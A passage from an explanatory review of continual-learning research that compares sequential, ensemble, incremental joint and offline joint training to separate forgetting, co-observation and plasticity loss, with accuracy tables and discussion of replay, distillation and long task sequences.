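- Ensemble baseline: as in the MiniImageNet study, this joins the features of backbone copies from every stage of the same training run.
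- Incremental joint training: the network continues from its previous weights, but at each stage it trains on all the chunks that have arrived so far.
- Offline joint training: a new network trains on all the data from the start.

The ensemble's advantage over plain sequential training measures forgetting. The paper attributes any advantage of incremental joint training over the ensemble to co-observation, meaning that the network had the data together while it was learning. It attributes any further advantage of offline joint training to loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn after long training.

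The argument for a co-observation effect is that networks tend to learn the simplest features that solve the current data. If a network can solve the first chunk without some more general feature, it may never learn that feature, in which case perfect memory would not help.

### A demonstration with noisy digits

The paper first shows the effect on MNIST's handwritten digits. A small network learns to tell odd digits from even ones on clean images. It then learns to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9) on images with heavy random noise. The test is to tell odd digits from even ones on noisy images, which combines the first task's labels with the second task's noise.

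Averaged over three runs, probe accuracy was lowest for plain sequential training, higher for the ensemble and highest for the two kinds of joint training. These results appear only in a plot, without numerical values.

A noisy 3 and a noisy 4 illustrate why saved copies are not enough. The copy from after the first task has features that separate odd from even, but it was never trained on noisy images, and noise may scramble those features. The copy from after the second task handles noise, but that task did not train it to tell 3 from 4, because both are small. The probe therefore gets an unreliable odd/even feature and a reliable small/large feature, and no weighted sum of the two reliably separates odd from even. In joint training, both tasks train the same early layers, so the odd/even task can build on layers that the size task makes resistant to noise.

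The test is a good illustration that the effect can occur, but it was designed to need exactly this combination, so it doesn't show how common or large the effect is in ordinary training.

### Four random chunks of photographs

The main experiments use CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The paper splits each dataset at random into four chunks that all contain every class, so the data distribution stays the same from chunk to chunk. Supervised training and Barlow Twins use a ResNet-18. I-JEPA uses a ViT-B. It predicts the features of hidden parts of an image instead of their pixels, and a slowly moving average of the network supplies the target features.

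All four ways of training take the same total number of steps, which Yoon and colleagues did not control for. On ImageNet-100, supervised training takes 11,070 steps per chunk, or 90 passes through each chunk's roughly 31,500 images. Offline joint training makes 90 passes through the whole dataset. The table gives linear-probe accuracy after the fourth chunk, in percent.

| | Sequential | Ensemble | Incremental joint | Offline joint |
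|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, supervised | 64.64 | 70.39 | 74.29 | 75.18 |
| ImageNet-100, supervised | 78.27 | 80.55 | 82.75 | 83.68 |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 69.25 | 71.25 | 73.50 | 76.42 |
| ImageNet-100, I-JEPA | 53.83 | 59.82 | 62.64 | 69.35 |

Subtracting neighbouring columns gives the three parts of the gap, in percentage points.

| | Forgetting | Co-observation | Loss of plasticity | Forgetting as a share of the gap |
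|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, supervised | 5.75 | 3.90 | 0.89 | 55% |
| ImageNet-100, supervised | 2.28 | 2.20 | 0.93 | 42% |
| ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.92 | 28% |
| ImageNet-100, I-JEPA | 5.99 | 2.82 | 6.71 | 39% |

The co-observation differences are several times their standard errors, and they persisted in supervised training with ImageNet-100 split into 8 or 12 chunks.

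The last part of the gap is harder to interpret. Incremental joint training runs the same number of steps at every stage, although the later stages have more data. By the end, it has processed each image in the first chunk about 188 times and each image in the last chunk about 23 times, whereas offline training processes every image 90 times. Some of the difference that the paper calls loss of plasticity may therefore come from this imbalance. The label-free runs also restarted their learning-rate schedule on every chunk, which could contribute to the difference.

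The imbalance doesn't weaken the case for co-observation. Incremental joint training did better than the ensemble with far fewer passes through the newest images, even though the ensemble's copies came from a network that had processed every image 90 times.

### How much a sequential network accumulates

Supervised probe accuracy on ImageNet-100 was about 73.2% after the first chunk. The other three chunks added 5.0 points under plain sequential training, 7.3 with the ensemble and 9.5 under incremental joint training. The sequential network accumulated useful features, but its gain was only about half of what joint training achieved with all the earlier data available. Keeping every old feature, as the ensemble does, would have closed about half of the 4.5-point gap.

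I-JEPA showed no accumulation by this measure, since its sequential probe accuracy fell from 55.9% to 53.8% while the ensemble's rose to 59.8%. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, SimMIM's probe accuracy on the first task usually rose. One likely reason for the difference is that I-JEPA processed about 12.6 million images on its first chunk alone, more than SimMIM processed in the whole nine-task sequence, so it had learned more that it could forget and was less likely to improve with further training. Masked training may also be more stable when the targets are fixed pixels, as in SimMIM, than when they are features that change with the network, as in I-JEPA.

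These results suggest that sequential training would not match joint training even if the network kept its old features. However, every chunk contained the same classes, and the networks were evaluated only with linear probes. The results therefore do not show how well the networks would transfer to a new task, or how much of the gap would remain after fine-tuning.

### Is the ensemble a fair stand-in for perfect memory?

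The split between forgetting and co-observation depends on the ensemble, which only approximates a single network that forgets nothing. Like the MiniImageNet study, the paper tests a compressed ensemble with no more features than one network. It compresses the features with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most. Compression changed supervised accuracy by less than 0.2 points, raised the Barlow Twins ensemble from 71.25% to 71.53%, and lowered the I-JEPA ensemble from 59.82% to 58.83%. The compressed ensemble still has the general advantage of combining several networks, so it may overstate forgetting and understate co-observation.

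There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the saved copies come from a network that was forgetting as it trained, so each new chunk had fewer old features to build on. A learner with perfect memory might have learned more from the later chunks. The paper tests this by building the ensemble from networks trained with distillation, the kind of penalty that LwF uses. The new ensemble was slightly better for Barlow Twins and no better for supervised training, and in both cases it remained well below incremental joint training. This suggests that the bias is small, although distillation does not prevent all forgetting.

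*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* acknowledges that an ideal baseline would have the same number of parameters as the original network. It also notes that models with billions of parameters may behave differently. It does not argue that co-observation generally matters as much as forgetting, and it predicts that co-observation matters less when a strong pre-trained model changes only slightly than when pre-training broadly changes the backbone.

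### What the network gains from having the data together

The random chunks come from *Chunking* (Lee and Storkey, 2023), which used them to separate the effect of splitting data from the effect of changing it. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with DER++, a replay method, reached an output accuracy of 73.7% with all the data at once, 63.4% with ten random chunks and 53.0% with ten tasks of different classes. About half of the loss therefore occurred without any change in the kind of data.

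Lee and Storkey attribute the gap to forgetting. In a version with 50 chunks and no replay, the network classified all of a chunk's training images correctly right after training on them, but its accuracy on those images soon fell to about the level of new images. This shows that the network forgot what it had memorised about particular images, but not that it lost general features, and its accuracy on new images was rising at the same time. The ensemble results suggest that even a network that kept everything would have fallen short of joint training.

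For random chunks, the benefit of "co-observation" may largely be the benefit of training on a bigger sample. A network that makes 90 passes through 31,500 images can fit details that happen to work for those images, and joining four such networks does not turn those details into general features. Chunk size would then matter a great deal. Lee and Storkey found that accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from around 73% with all 50,000 images together to around 45% with chunks of 1,000. Hu and colleagues, whose chunks had about 320,000 images, found a gap of only about one point between sequential and joint label-free training. They used a different method and tested on other datasets, but the comparison suggests that co-observation may add little when each chunk is large and varied.

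When the chunks contain different classes, training on them together can also teach the network to distinguish classes from different chunks. In *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks. They trained one backbone with a loss that compared every class with all the others, and another with a loss that compared classes only within their own task. They then froze each backbone and trained the head on all the classes. With all the old images kept in memory, accuracy was 66.8% with comparisons across tasks and 56.6% without them. Both networks had access to the same images, so the ten-point difference came from which classes the loss compared.

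Features learned from one task at a time can also be misleading. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of pictures of simple objects. The correct answer is "yes" if a picture contains both a sphere and a small cube. In the first task, a blue object also appears in every "yes" picture and in none of the "no" pictures. A metal object gives the answer away in the second task and a large object does in the third, but each shortcut fails on the other tasks.

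A ResNet-18 trained on the three tasks together got 95.7% on new pictures without the shortcuts, so it had learned the real rule. One trained on the tasks in sequence, with replay of 100 stored images, got 51.0%, barely above chance. Saving a copy of the network after each task would probably not have helped much, because the copies would mostly have learned to detect blue, metal and large objects.

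The same experiment shows that co-observation and plasticity are hard to separate. When Busch and colleagues kept all the old data and trained on the growing collection (incremental joint training), accuracy was only 72.6%. The four-way comparison would count the missing 23 points as loss of plasticity. But the network may have failed because it learned a shortcut before it had access to the data that contradicted it. In that case, the loss would come from not having all the data together from the start, which later training on the full collection did not fully correct.

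### What replay and distillation add

Replay mixes stored images with new ones, so it can restore some co-observation as well as reduce forgetting. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* tests buffers that keep 1,250, 6,250 or 12,500 images from each earlier chunk of ImageNet-100. By the last stage, they hold about 3%, 15% and 30% of the whole dataset. The paper also tests distillation methods that store no images, using LwF for supervised training and CaSSLe for Barlow Twins. CaSSLe trains a small extra network to predict the old features from the new ones. The table gives final probe accuracy in percent.

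| | Supervised | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 78.27 | 69.25 | 53.83 |
| Replay, 3% | 79.41 | 69.68 | 54.79 |
| Replay, 15% | 80.55 | 71.63 | 56.59 |
| Replay, 30% | 81.27 | 72.59 | 60.21 |
| Distillation | 79.93 | 72.07 | not tested |
| Ensemble | 80.55 | 71.25 | 59.82 |
| Incremental joint | 82.75 | 73.50 | 62.64 |

The paper concludes that, for all three objectives, a 15% buffer matches the ensemble and a 30% buffer closes half of the remaining gap to incremental joint training. The table fully supports this only for Barlow Twins. With I-JEPA, the 15% buffer was 3.2 points below the ensemble. The 30% buffer closed about 60% of the remaining gap for Barlow Twins, 33% for supervised training and 14% for I-JEPA, where the gain over the ensemble was smaller than the standard error.

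Still, large buffers did better than the ensemble for supervised training and Barlow Twins. If the ensemble is a true upper limit on what preventing forgetting can achieve, something else must have contributed. Longer training cannot be the reason, because the number of training steps was the same. With the largest buffer, more than half the images in an average batch during the last stage were old, so this was close to joint training. The small buffers that most continual-learning studies use would provide much less co-observation of old and new images.

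Replay might also help by preserving plasticity. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, report that plasticity loss disappeared in several tasks when they added replay and processed the stored data with transformers. They suspect that the transformers learned from the stored examples as inputs, without changing their weights. That mechanism would not apply to a ResNet-18, so it probably does not explain the ImageNet-100 results.

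According to the paper, distillation prevents forgetting but cannot provide co-observation, and so performs about as well as the ensemble. LwF fits this fairly well, finishing 0.6 points below the ensemble. CaSSLe finished 0.8 points above the ensemble, or 0.5 above the PCA-compressed ensemble. The difference is small, but it closed 36% of the gap to incremental joint training, slightly more than the 30% buffer did for supervised training. If CaSSLe can pass the ensemble without any old images, passing the ensemble does not prove co-observation. The ensemble's result may be too low an estimate of what a single network can do when it retains old features and keeps improving them.

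### Whether the gains can continue over long sequences

In much longer sequences, loss of plasticity may make a network harder to fine-tune on a new task, even if it has accumulated useful features.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks on thousands of tasks, each to tell two ImageNet classes apart. With well-chosen settings, accuracy on new tasks first rose to as much as 88% and then fell, although the tasks did not get harder. By the 2,000th task, the networks were little or no better than a linear classifier. Improvement over the first few tasks therefore does not rule out a severe decline later.

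In a second experiment, they added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time and kept training on all the old ones, as in incremental joint training. The network did better than one retrained from scratch until it had 40 classes, but was 5% less accurate with all 100. This gap in accuracy took 20 stages to develop, which may be why the four-chunk experiment found a difference of only 0.9 points on the same dataset.

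Sun and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for vision transformers. In their 200-task experiment on CIFAR-100, the fully trainable ViT-B had an average accuracy of 59.0%, which was 14.9% below that of a network reset to random weights before every task. The features and weights left by earlier tasks were therefore, on average, a worse starting point than random weights. If the same happened in continual pre-training, fine-tuning accuracy on a held-out task would eventually stop rising and could fall below that of a network trained from random weights.

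But the experiment doesn't directly test this. Each task had only about 2,500 training images, the network trained with labels throughout, and the test tasks were part of the sequence. Label-free training on larger and more varied tasks might preserve plasticity for longer.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, did use a held-out task, though with language models. They trained models on eight languages in a repeating cycle, with 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of one language at a time. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy. For larger models, Vietnamese first became easier to learn and later harder. The 83-million-parameter model, about the size of ViT-B, began to get worse at learning Vietnamese after seven cycles, or 56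 tasks.

They estimate that the decline begins after T tasks, where

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

and P is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The effects were small, however. The largest model, with 314 million parameters, improved by just over 1.5% on their measure before the trend reversed. The formula also depends on the size of the language tasks, so it cannot predict when a vision model would start to decline.

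Smaller models also lost plasticity when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages from the start. Long training can therefore be enough to cause the loss, but abrupt task changes may make it worse. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found much less plasticity loss when they replaced sudden switches with gradual ones, for example by slowly changing the proportions of old and new data. Benchmarks with abrupt switches may therefore exaggerate the problem for models whose data change slowly. Some of the benefit of mixing could also come from co-observation, since the network sees old and new data together.

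Some remedies work, but not equally well for every architecture. Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline in their image experiments by continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random weights. A penalty on large weights also kept accuracy improving for at least 5,000 of the two-class tasks. Sun and colleagues found that resetting units hardly helped a ViT-B, but optimisers that control the size or direction of each update helped more. Their own optimiser, ARROW, raised average accuracy over ten CIFAR-100 tasks from 57.2% to 64.2%. With so few tasks, though, an optimiser can raise the average just by training the network better on each task, without preserving any plasticity.
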